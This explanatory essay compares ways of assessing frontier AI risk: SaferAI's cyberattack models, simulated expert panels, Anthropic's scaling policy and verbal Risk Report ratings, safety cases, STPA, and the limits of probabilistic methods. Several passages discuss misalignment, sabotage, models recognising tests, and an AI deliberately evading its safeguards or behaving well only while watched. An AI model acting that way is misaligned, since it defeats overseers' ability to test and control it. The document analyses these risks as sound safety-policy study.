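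The researchers also use Shapley attribution to divide the increase in risk among the factors. A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors change. In the example, going from 10 groups to 15 adds $51 million a year if it happens first and $128 million if it happens last, because each new group then makes more attempts and succeeds more often. A Shapley value is the average contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues calculate it on the logarithm of the damage, where the order makes no difference and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew. The contributions are 0.41 for the number of groups, 0.22 for attempts and 0.69 for the chance of success. The method therefore attributes 52 per cent of the increase to the chance of success, 31 per cent to the number of groups and 17 per cent to attempts.

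### Language models as estimators

The other eight scenarios needed thousands of estimates, too many to ask experts for, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead. They had it play five characters, including a network defender and a former intelligence analyst, and one human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense because, under the question's terms, that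 AI could also do all the easier tasks.

The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because an estimator that simply repeated the baseline for each stage might have done nearly as well. The researchers had given the model those baselines. For the AI of late 2025, the model's most likely values for the five main technical stages were only about 2 to 11 percentage points higher.

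*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. (Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyberattack study.) Panels of five simulated experts predicted how well an AI agent had done on a security benchmark, given the scores of other agents. With the two leading models used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

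Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's studies with simulated experts. In an earlier study, two panels of human experts had differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels again came close to the humans on probabilities and diverged on quantities. They also underestimated ransom sizes by a wide margin, and their written reasoning showed why. SaferAI wanted the amount paid by a victim who does pay, $550,000 in the baseline, but the instructions also mentioned that only 30 per cent of victims pay, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median.

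This is an advantage over human panels, which are harder to reconvene to fix a badly worded question. But the simulated experts are less independent than they seem. In the first round, two characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same character played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the characters saw a summary of one another's arguments, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

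### What the nine models showed

SaferAI's researchers compared three levels of AI: no AI, the best AI available at the time of the study in late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can solve every task they used from both benchmarks. For ransomware against smaller firms, the human experts' median estimate of annual damage rose with each level, and so did their uncertainty. The language model's figures for the same scenario were as follows.

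| AI available to attackers | Most likely annual damage | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple multiplication) | $102 million | |
| Late 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

In the language model's estimates, late-2025 AI hardly changed the most likely outcome. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and the possibility of very large losses raises the average well above the most likely value. The ratio falls to about 100 for the more capable AI. The human experts instead gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the AI became more capable. Their view seems more reasonable, since nobody had seen what such an AI could do.

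Late-2025 AI raised the average estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for deceptive emails and invoice fraud. It lowered the estimate for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how the model expressed its uncertainty. They calculate the average of a quantity as (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6. If the baseline runs from 50 to 600, with 100 most likely, the average is 175. If the language model then raises the most likely value to 110 but gives a range of only 50 to 170, the average falls to 110, which makes AI appear to hinder attackers even though the model's most likely value rose because AI helps them.

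No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, but the number of attempts was never the main one. The language model predicted that more attempts would attract more police attention.

Estimated damage rose much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. The researchers suggest that BountyBench tasks are harder and closer to real attacks, so experts learn more when a model solves them. The set-up may also have contributed, because the researchers had tied BountyBench to the numbers of attackers and attempts, which have no upper limit.

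The main obstacles for attackers also changed. In the ransomware scenario without AI, attackers failed more often at gaining higher privileges on the victim's system than at spreading through its network. With late-2025 AI, the reverse was true. Getting in was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but mattered less once the AI could solve both benchmarks. A company that planned its defences around the step where attackers fail most often today might therefore have to change them as AI improves. SaferAI hopes for this kind of finding, though this one rests on what nine people expected rather than on observed attacks.

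In these papers, "current" AI means models available to the researchers by October 2025, some of which were already older. The Cybench level came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55 per cent of the tasks it attempted. The BountyBench level came from an OpenAI system that had solved 12.5 per cent, and BountyBench's public leaderboard did not yet include newer models. AI has improved greatly since then, so the hypothetical AI in the table's bottom row may now be a better guide to what attackers can use than the AI in the middle row. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that models are reaching the top of existing benchmarks, where further gains in ability no longer raise the score. They favoured more realistic tests, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses.

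### Independence, defences and the missing test

SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and list more than a dozen limitations. One is that the model treats the factors as independent, apart from the link through the AI's ability. But if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will probably join in and each will try more often. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and the number of attempts per group each year is equally likely to be 200 or 400. If the two are independent, the average is 15 × 300 = 4,500 attempts a year, with a one in four chance of the worst case, 8,000. If they rise and fall together, the average is 5,000 and the chance of the worst case is one in two. The researchers could model such links, but they would have to ask the experts for more estimates.

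The models also hold defences constant, which the researchers justify by saying that attackers usually adopt new tools faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but firms that lose more money to crime will spend more on security, and AI can help them find flaws in their own software. Holding defences constant probably makes the estimates too high, while assuming independence probably makes them too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. The models also cannot cover kinds of attack that do not exist yet.

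Nobody has compared the estimates with real attacks, which is the most serious gap. Applying the method nine times does not show that its answers are right, although Murray and colleagues call it "validated through extensive application". Until someone makes that comparison, the researchers recommend using the results for relative judgements, such as which defences to improve first. Those judgements also depend on the untested estimates, though an error that affected every scenario equally would cancel out. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that breaking the risk into parts improves on asking experts for the total.

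SaferAI has published the full baseline for the ransomware scenario and promised to release all nine models. It has also started to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where there is much less evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cybersecurity experts can base their judgements on decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have not happened. However, the rarity of such attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline. SaferAI's researchers are trying a different, more qualitative approach to the risk that people lose control of an AI system, although the methodology paper listed this among the risks the method should cover.

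GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, asked experts about computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, gives the experts' estimates of how the risk would change if AI that can help build destructive worms became widely available. The median estimate of the chance of at least one attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more of damage roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. SaferAI's method asks experts for averages and leaves them to allow for rare disasters in their heads, which SaferAI acknowledges is a weakness. GovAI avoided this by asking for the chance of a very large loss. But GovAI's sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

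A number can also show how much larger a feared event would be than anything that has happened before. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series includes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far.

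## The case for reasoned argument and verbal ratings

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its first capability thresholds in September 2023. Eleven other AI companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis on GovAI's blog. When a model nears a threshold, these companies use written arguments rather than probabilities to assess whether their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic publishes the fullest arguments. In its Risk Reports of February and August 2026, it rated the danger from its models as "low" or "very low" without strictly defining either term. SaferAI's researchers would prefer numerical estimates, but a written argument can use some evidence that is hard to turn into a probability.

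### From test to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

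Testers start with quick tests of what the model knows about biology. If it does badly, they can easily conclude that the risk is low. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, as it explained when it rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026). But a model that passes the tests might still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

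In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the safeguards that go with the threshold, without waiting for certainty. Filters called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers. Staff vet the few users exempt from the filters, and the company pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. Other controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model.

"Significantly" is as vague as the "meaningful" in OpenAI's threshold for the same danger, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. But "counterfactual" means that the tester should compare a novice who has the model with one who doesn't. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in its threshold for new types of weapon, and suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed date is useful because a company that compared each model with the one before might never find a significant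 difference. Anthropic also explains roughly what other vague words in that threshold mean. The "small number" of experts whom a model might replace means hundreds, for instance, and a catastrophe means something at least comparable to COVID-19.

The threshold for automated research is more exact. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress in AI, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

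More exact wording hasn't made the threshold easy to apply. Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026 and admits that it is hard to make measurable. The July version excludes the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company also tests whether models can diagnose problems that its staff have already solved. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8 per cent on this test, below the 85 per cent that the company thinks would indicate that a model could fully replace its researchers.

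METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the evidence with access to confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic treats a doubled pace as an early warning. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had announced it had activated part of its policy.

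### Why Anthropic stopped fixing tests in advance

A company that names its tests in advance has less room to explain away a bad result. In October 2024, Anthropic nevertheless stopped doing this and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that a test chosen in advance might miss a new danger or trigger precautions long before a model was dangerous. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one.

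Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, takes the same approach to future safeguards. Anthropic had found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", so the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue. For known weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic lists measures that such an argument will probably need, but gives no test for telling a strong argument from a weak one. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

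The "strong argument" is also a recommendation to the whole industry, not an unconditional promise by Anthropic. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons, but commits only to keeping its safeguards at least as good as they are now. For its most capable future models, it promises to require a strong argument if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

The older policy had implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund regret the loss of that commitment, though they doubted that the company would ever have paused. They also report the defence that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy reduces that incentive, but mainly by attaching fewer consequences to the admission.

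Under a policy of this kind, a threshold determines only when a developer must make an argument, and the argument must address harm. That is a good reply to SaferAI's objection that thresholds measure ability and not harm. Similarly, a planning authority might require a safety study from any site that stores more than 50 tonnes of ammonia, even though tonnage doesn't measure the danger to the neighbours. Ability is a sensible trigger because it can be tested before release, and because a model that is no help in making a weapon adds nothing to the risk of one, however many people use it. The reply works only if someone then assesses the harm. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, which cover the risk that remains after safeguards. But SaferAI also objected that companies can't tell how much risk their safeguards remove, and Anthropic's answer to that is a phrase such as "likely to be mitigated".

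### Claims, arguments and evidence

Anthropic's "strong argument" is close to a safety case, which operators of British oil platforms have had to submit since the Piper Alpha disaster. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases first, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

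A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a household water heater, the claim might be that the tank will not burst. The argument would be that the relief valve opens even if every heating control fails, and that nothing can disable both at once. The evidence would be the valve's test records and an inspection for mineral scale. Without the argument, a reader might accept the valve's excellent test record and never ask whether scale could seize it.

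Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In one published example, no argument connected the evidence to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Presumably the argument would have had to explain why a model that fails the tests would also fail in a real attack, perhaps by showing that the tests cover the skills an attacker needs and that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

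Feakins and colleagues object most to the timing of AI safety cases. These usually concern a finished model and whether to release it, whereas engineers start a safety case at the design stage and keep it up to date until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. An AI developer could similarly record how it changed a model's training to limit what the model knows about weapons. Feakins and colleagues fear that the absence of such a record will lead to "paper safety", in which a company uses a document merely to approve what it has already decided. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries used.

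They are right that the argument should begin earlier, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength. AI developers can't predict the effects of a change in training nearly as well, so their safety cases will have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

Another worry is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. The committee that audited NASA after the *Challenger* accident found this in the agency's written rationales for accepting risks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm the reasoning of the people who write them, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Other researchers suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities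 such as the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Despite that history, an opposing argument could still help a reviewer, who otherwise hears only one side.

### A formula filled with words

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four dangers.

| Danger | Rating, February 2026 |
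|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research in key fields | Very low |
| AI helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

By August Anthropic had widened the first category to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here means that a model reasons or behaves in a way that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. An honest mistake doesn't count. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models in use by mid-July and runs to 186 pages. Anthropic begins its analysis of misalignment with a formula that Kaplan and Garrick's readers would recognise:

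risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The company applies this to three kinds of misalignment and adds the results. It fills in the terms with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
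| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |

Each entry has a chain of reasoning behind it. Anthropic gives four grounds for the "very unlikely" in the second row: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each ground alone makes severe, widespread misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic judges that together they make it "very unlikely".

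The combined strength of four moderate reasons depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even, and each reason divides them by three. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. If all four depend on the same assumption, they count as only one reason, and the odds fall only to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, is such an assumption. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. This is the equivalent of a common-cause failure in a fault tree, and Anthropic identified it without using numbers.

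To cover what the formula omits, Anthropic also claims that its list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe is good enough, and that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is "low". The first claim resembles the "other" row in Kaplan and Garrick's table. Thezvi doubts that claim, because showing that eight foreseen dangers are under control is weak evidence about an unforeseen one.

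The overall rating for misalignment in August was "low". It had been "very low but not negligible" in February, and in an April update on a new model, Anthropic had called the risk very low but higher than before. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" in August, but raised the rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

Another rating changed after the fact. Anthropic discovered that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, as a security blogger reported in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then revised February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research was also "low" in August. (The same blogger describes it as unchanged, but the February summary gives "very low".)

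### What an argument can use

The best reason for writing an argument is that much of the evidence about AI cannot be expressed as a frequency. Anthropic, for example, has deliberately trained models to misbehave and studied the results. These experiments help show whether misbehaviour could arise by accident and whether testers would notice it, but they are not a random sample of anything, so nobody can calculate a meaningful failure rate from them. An expert could still use them to estimate a probability, as Kaplan and Garrick would recommend, but readers would need the expert's reasoning, which a safety case contains, to judge how reliable the estimate was.

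A written argument can also show where it is weakest. Anthropic lists ways its assessment of misalignment could be wrong, including that abilities may change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Probabilistic studies can list their limitations too, but a hurried reader may remember only the total, which can give an impression of certainty that a rating of "low" does not. This happened with the Reactor Safety Study, whose executive summary made the results seem more certain than the team's analysis justified.

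Finally, a company can publish an argument before it has any data on accidents or any agreement about their probability. In the August report, Anthropic admits that its staff have no consensus on how likely automated research is to cause a catastrophe. They agree only that one is "at least plausible" if AI can do nearly everything that human researchers do. A single number would have hidden this disagreement, but a range, which SaferAI's method produces, would have shown it better than "plausible" does. The advantage of words here is mostly practical, because Anthropic could publish without first settling the question, and regulators and rival companies could start criticising the reasoning.

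### What "low" commits Anthropic to

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find fault with an argument made in words. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, and criticised the rigour of the argument. New facts can also change a rating, as the classifier gap shows. Anthropic changed its rating after it found that a safeguard it had relied on was not fully working.

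Because verbal ratings have an order, a reader can even catch a contradiction between them. Anthropic thought its arguments would probably support a total of "very low", yet it rated one part of that total, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Thezvi points out that a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low".

The ratings don't allow much more than that. The second row of the table, for example, rates misalignment as "very unlikely" to exist and Anthropic as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does. One reader might take these to mean a 1 in 20 chance and a 60 per cent chance. The chance of misalignment that safeguards would fail to contain is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. Another reader might take them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 per cent, which gives 1 in 5,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, yet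 both readers could agree with every word in the table. For the same reason, nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk rose by 10 per cent or increased tenfold between February and August.

Anthropic tried to explain "very low but not negligible" in a 2025 pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the phrase meant that the models did not pose "a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. The explanation is still vague, because it does not make clear how much risk is "significant" or how large a contribution counts.

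After reading the August report, Thezvi leaned towards rating the risk "medium". Its arguments were weaker than he had expected, and they left him slightly less confident that the risk was low. But he thinks "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so it is unclear whether he disagrees with Anthropic about the risk or only about the word. He expects companies to treat thresholds just as loosely. He predicts that a company will change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will act on an obviously dangerous model even if it falls short of the threshold.

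The vagueness matters most when Anthropic uses its ratings to justify a decision. In February it concluded that the risks were low and that its work therefore passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The result of such a test depends on how low the risks are. For a disaster that would kill ten million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance means an average of 10,000 deaths, and a 1 in a million chance means an average of ten. Many people would call both chances low, but they would want much larger benefits to accept the first.

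Events could not easily have refuted a number either. If Anthropic had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and one had followed, it could have blamed bad luck. But readers could have compared the number with one from an earlier report or another company.

Anthropic could allow such comparisons without claiming much precision by stating the range of probabilities that each word covers. It already does something similar for the size of a harm. The February report defines a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as a rise of at least half, for example from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. Defining "low" in the same way would give critics a range to dispute, but Anthropic's staff would first have to agree which range the evidence supports.

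## The case that AI does not meet the conditions for probabilistic assessment

Some critics think the evidence about AI is too thin to support even a range of probabilities, at least for the worst outcomes. They think AI lacks the conditions that made probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) work for reactors. Analysts could list most of the ways a reactor might fail and count how often its pumps and valves broke down. The design stayed much the same for years, and hardly anyone was trying to cause an accident. Reactors never met these conditions perfectly, so the critics' case depends on how far short AI falls, which varies a lot from one AI risk to another.

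### A bounded list of failures

A reactor is dangerous mainly because of the radioactive material in its core. Almost every serious accident has to damage the core and release that material, so analysts can start from a few end states and work backwards. A general-purpose AI model has no such short list of end states, because the same model might help a criminal write malicious software, advise a chemist and run part of a company's network. Jackson and colleagues, who published findings from their workshop of 22 experts in September 2026, regard this as the crucial difference from nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers can specify in advance how a system fails. An AI model can also fail without anyone noticing, because its wrong answers may look as good as its right ones.

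Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates of AI risk are in effect lower bounds, because analysts are likely to miss some scenarios. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards, but a regulator checking whether the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. Calling the estimates lower bounds also assumes that the figures for the listed scenarios are right. If a list covers half of the true risk and the analysts overestimate that half threefold, their total is 1.5 times the true risk. SaferAI's cyberattack models could overestimate risk in this way because they hold defences constant.

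Reactor analysts never had a complete list of dangers either. Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021), of Idaho National Laboratory, note in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* that no tool can prove a risk model complete. The Reactor Safety Study left out failures of the seals on the main coolant pumps and underestimated the risk from very long power cuts, like the one at Fukushima. Smith and colleagues recommend keeping part of the permitted risk in reserve for unknown dangers. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and analysts think they have missed about half of the risk, the known half must stay below 1 in 2,000. NASA can judge the size of such a reserve from the Shuttle's history. Nobody has a comparable history for advanced AI, so the size of the reserve would be a guess.

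Another reply is to search for scenarios more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a version of PRA for AI by Wisakanto and others, in which assessors work through a fixed classification of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, instead of starting from well-known scenarios, and then report the risk in bands. A systematic search should make omissions rarer, but it can't produce a complete list of scenarios, because new models keep acquiring abilities.

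### Parts with failure records

An AI model consists of billions of learned numbers, none of which works or fails on its own. Engineers therefore cannot count the failures of its parts as they can with a reactor's valves.

Software also fails differently from hardware. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts the random failures of hardware with the systematic failures of software. A valve wears out at a moment nobody can predict, while a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. Adding a second copy of the program doesn't protect against this, because the copy contains the same error.

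Engineers can still estimate how often those conditions arise. If a program fails on one request in 10,000, that rate holds as long as people keep making the same mix of requests. The estimate is no longer valid if people start using the program for something new, or if an attacker searches for requests that make it fail.

Many of the steps between an AI model and harm to a victim happen outside the model, and researchers can measure some of them. In a randomised trial, for example, they can give some novices access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with a task. Such a trial is the closest equivalent to testing a valve. Jackson and colleagues suggest using these trials to check single steps of a risk model when nobody can check the whole.

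Records of real attacks are of limited help in measuring AI's uplift to attackers, because public databases of software flaws usually don't show whether AI played a part in an attack. As more criminals use AI, data on attacks without it will also become scarce, and analysts will lose their baseline for comparison.

Analysts then have to combine the parts. A risk model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current risk models assume that the factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together, and an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack needs five abilities, and the next AI model has a 50 per cent chance of acquiring each. The chance that it acquires all five is about 3 per cent if the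 abilities are independent, but 50 per cent if they always arrive together.

The benchmark scores in SaferAI's models account for some of this. Estimating all 45 relationships separately would need data nobody has, and the extra guesses could make the result less certain. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use fewer factors.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

A device that disables a car if it moves with the engine off works well against thieves with tow trucks. On a ferry, the same device disables a whole deck of rental cars, and nobody can drive them off. No part has failed, so an engineer who listed the ways each part could break would not have predicted the problem.

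Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks accidents of this kind are becoming more important as software spreads. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that software rarely "fails". It does what its developers intended, but what they intended is unsafe where the software is used. Before an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, features that engineers deliberately built into the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control. In the 737 MAX crashes a sensor did fail, but MCAS then behaved as Boeing had designed it to.

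Leveson's alternative to fault trees is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and analysts judge risk by how well the controls enforce those limits rather than by the probability of failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) divides the method into four stages. The example below applies them to an imaginary AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers.

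1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as patients going untreated, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the agent becomes more capable than its safeguards allow for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns a hazard like this into a rule: safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the abilities and autonomy of the model in use.
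2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. The hospital's staff give the agent permissions, and its activity log tells them what it has done.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Staff might give a permission they should have withheld, or withdraw one too late.
4. They work out how that could happen. Perhaps the staff rely on accurate safety tests, but the supplier updates the agent between the tests and the decision. Everyone has followed the procedure and every part works, yet the agent now has powers that nobody has tested. The hospital could prevent this by requiring new tests after each update.

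STPA needs no failure rates, and engineers can begin it before they have a detailed design. But the hospital can't use it to decide which of a hundred such rules to pay for first, and analysts can overlook a scenario in STPA just as they can in a fault tree. Leveson writes that scientific comparisons with the older methods are only beginning.

Some critics overstate the case against PRA. In a presentation from AVIATE (2024), an aviation project at the University of Illinois, the speaker rejects the method for software, new designs and human error in complex systems, and says that every accident they had seen had a PRA showing that it could not happen. But someone who studies accidents doesn't see the ones that a PRA prevented, perhaps including an explosion in the furnace airlock at the Tooele incinerator. A fault tree can also include an event such as "software opens the valve at the wrong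 time", even if nothing is broken. Smith and colleagues describe a method called HAZCADS that uses STPA to find such events and then adds them to a fault tree. Leveson's objection is therefore weaker against using PRA to trace accidents than against using it to calculate their probability, since an analyst still has to estimate how often the software will open the valve at the wrong time.

### A design that keeps changing

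Traditional risk analysis assumes a static design, as Leveson (2004) observes in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. The Reactor Safety Study's team could analyse two plants and apply the results to a hundred reactors that would run for decades. By contrast, some of the AI models that SaferAI called "current" were already out of date when it published its study.

Each new model also starts with almost no record. Suppose a company uses a model for six months without a catastrophe and then replaces it. Under the standard formula for accident-free records, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the model's average rate was below six catastrophes a year. Experience with older models helps to the extent that the new one resembles them, but people worry about new models because of their new abilities. The conditions in which a model is used can change too. In a long cyberattack,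 attacker and defender may respond to each other for weeks, and a risk model that assumes fixed defences leaves this out.

Analysts could redo the estimate more often, as American nuclear plants do when their equipment changes. Participants in the workshop wanted analysts to record every assumption behind a risk model, and to update the model whenever a more capable AI appears or an assumption proves false, without waiting for a fixed date. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal from November, would continually re-estimate an AI system's risk from its observed behaviour. But its mathematical guarantees may depend on a well-calibrated model and effective regulation, which are hard to take for granted with AI. Regular updates would still be better than an old estimate, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field had enough people to make them.

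### Intelligent opponents

Nuclear regulators have mostly kept sabotage out of their probability estimates. When the NRC set its safety goals in 1986, it excluded sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and relied on fixed security requirements instead. A proposal made soon after the Reactor Safety Study would have extended the study's approach to attacks on nuclear facilities. Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, concluded that this would not work because estimates of attack probability could not meet the necessary statistical requirements.

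Smith and colleagues explain why attacks differ from accidents. The frequency of earthquakes is uncertain, but attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to a plant's defences, and their motives and resources change with events. Attackers can also make failures happen together that rarely would by chance, for example by disabling both a water heater's relief valve and its heating controls.

Defences also work differently when an intruder can choose where to attack. Suppose a plant has two entrances, and an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of getting through the first and a 20 per cent chance of getting through the second. If intruders choose at random, their average success rate is 25 per cent, and a stronger lock that cuts the first figure to 10 per cent reduces the average to 15 per cent. But an informed intruder was already using the first entrance and now switches to the second, so the success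 rate falls only from 30 to 20 per cent. Strengthening the second entrance instead would have left the informed intruder's success rate at 30 per cent.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a method that uses the difficulty of an attack in place of its likelihood. Analysts rate each possible attack by its difficulty and the damage it would do. They concentrate on attacks for which no alternative is both easier and more damaging, since a well-informed attacker has little reason to choose the rest. Plant operators can use the ratings to decide what to fix first, but a regulator can't use them to judge whether the plant is safe enough, because there is no frequency to compare with a limit. Capability thresholds for AI work in a similar way, because a test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon measures how much easier the attack has become.

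Some analysts reply that attacks and earthquakes differ only in degree. This argument is reasonable for common crimes. Each criminal makes choices, but those choices average out over thousands of ransomware attempts a year, and insurers price burglary cover on the same principle. The argument is much less reasonable for a single government's decision to sabotage a power grid.

If people lose control of an AI system, the system itself may be the opponent, and Jackson and colleagues include the possibility that it deliberately evades its safeguards. Unlike a valve, which works the same whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over. A thousand good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

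### Estimates of human extinction

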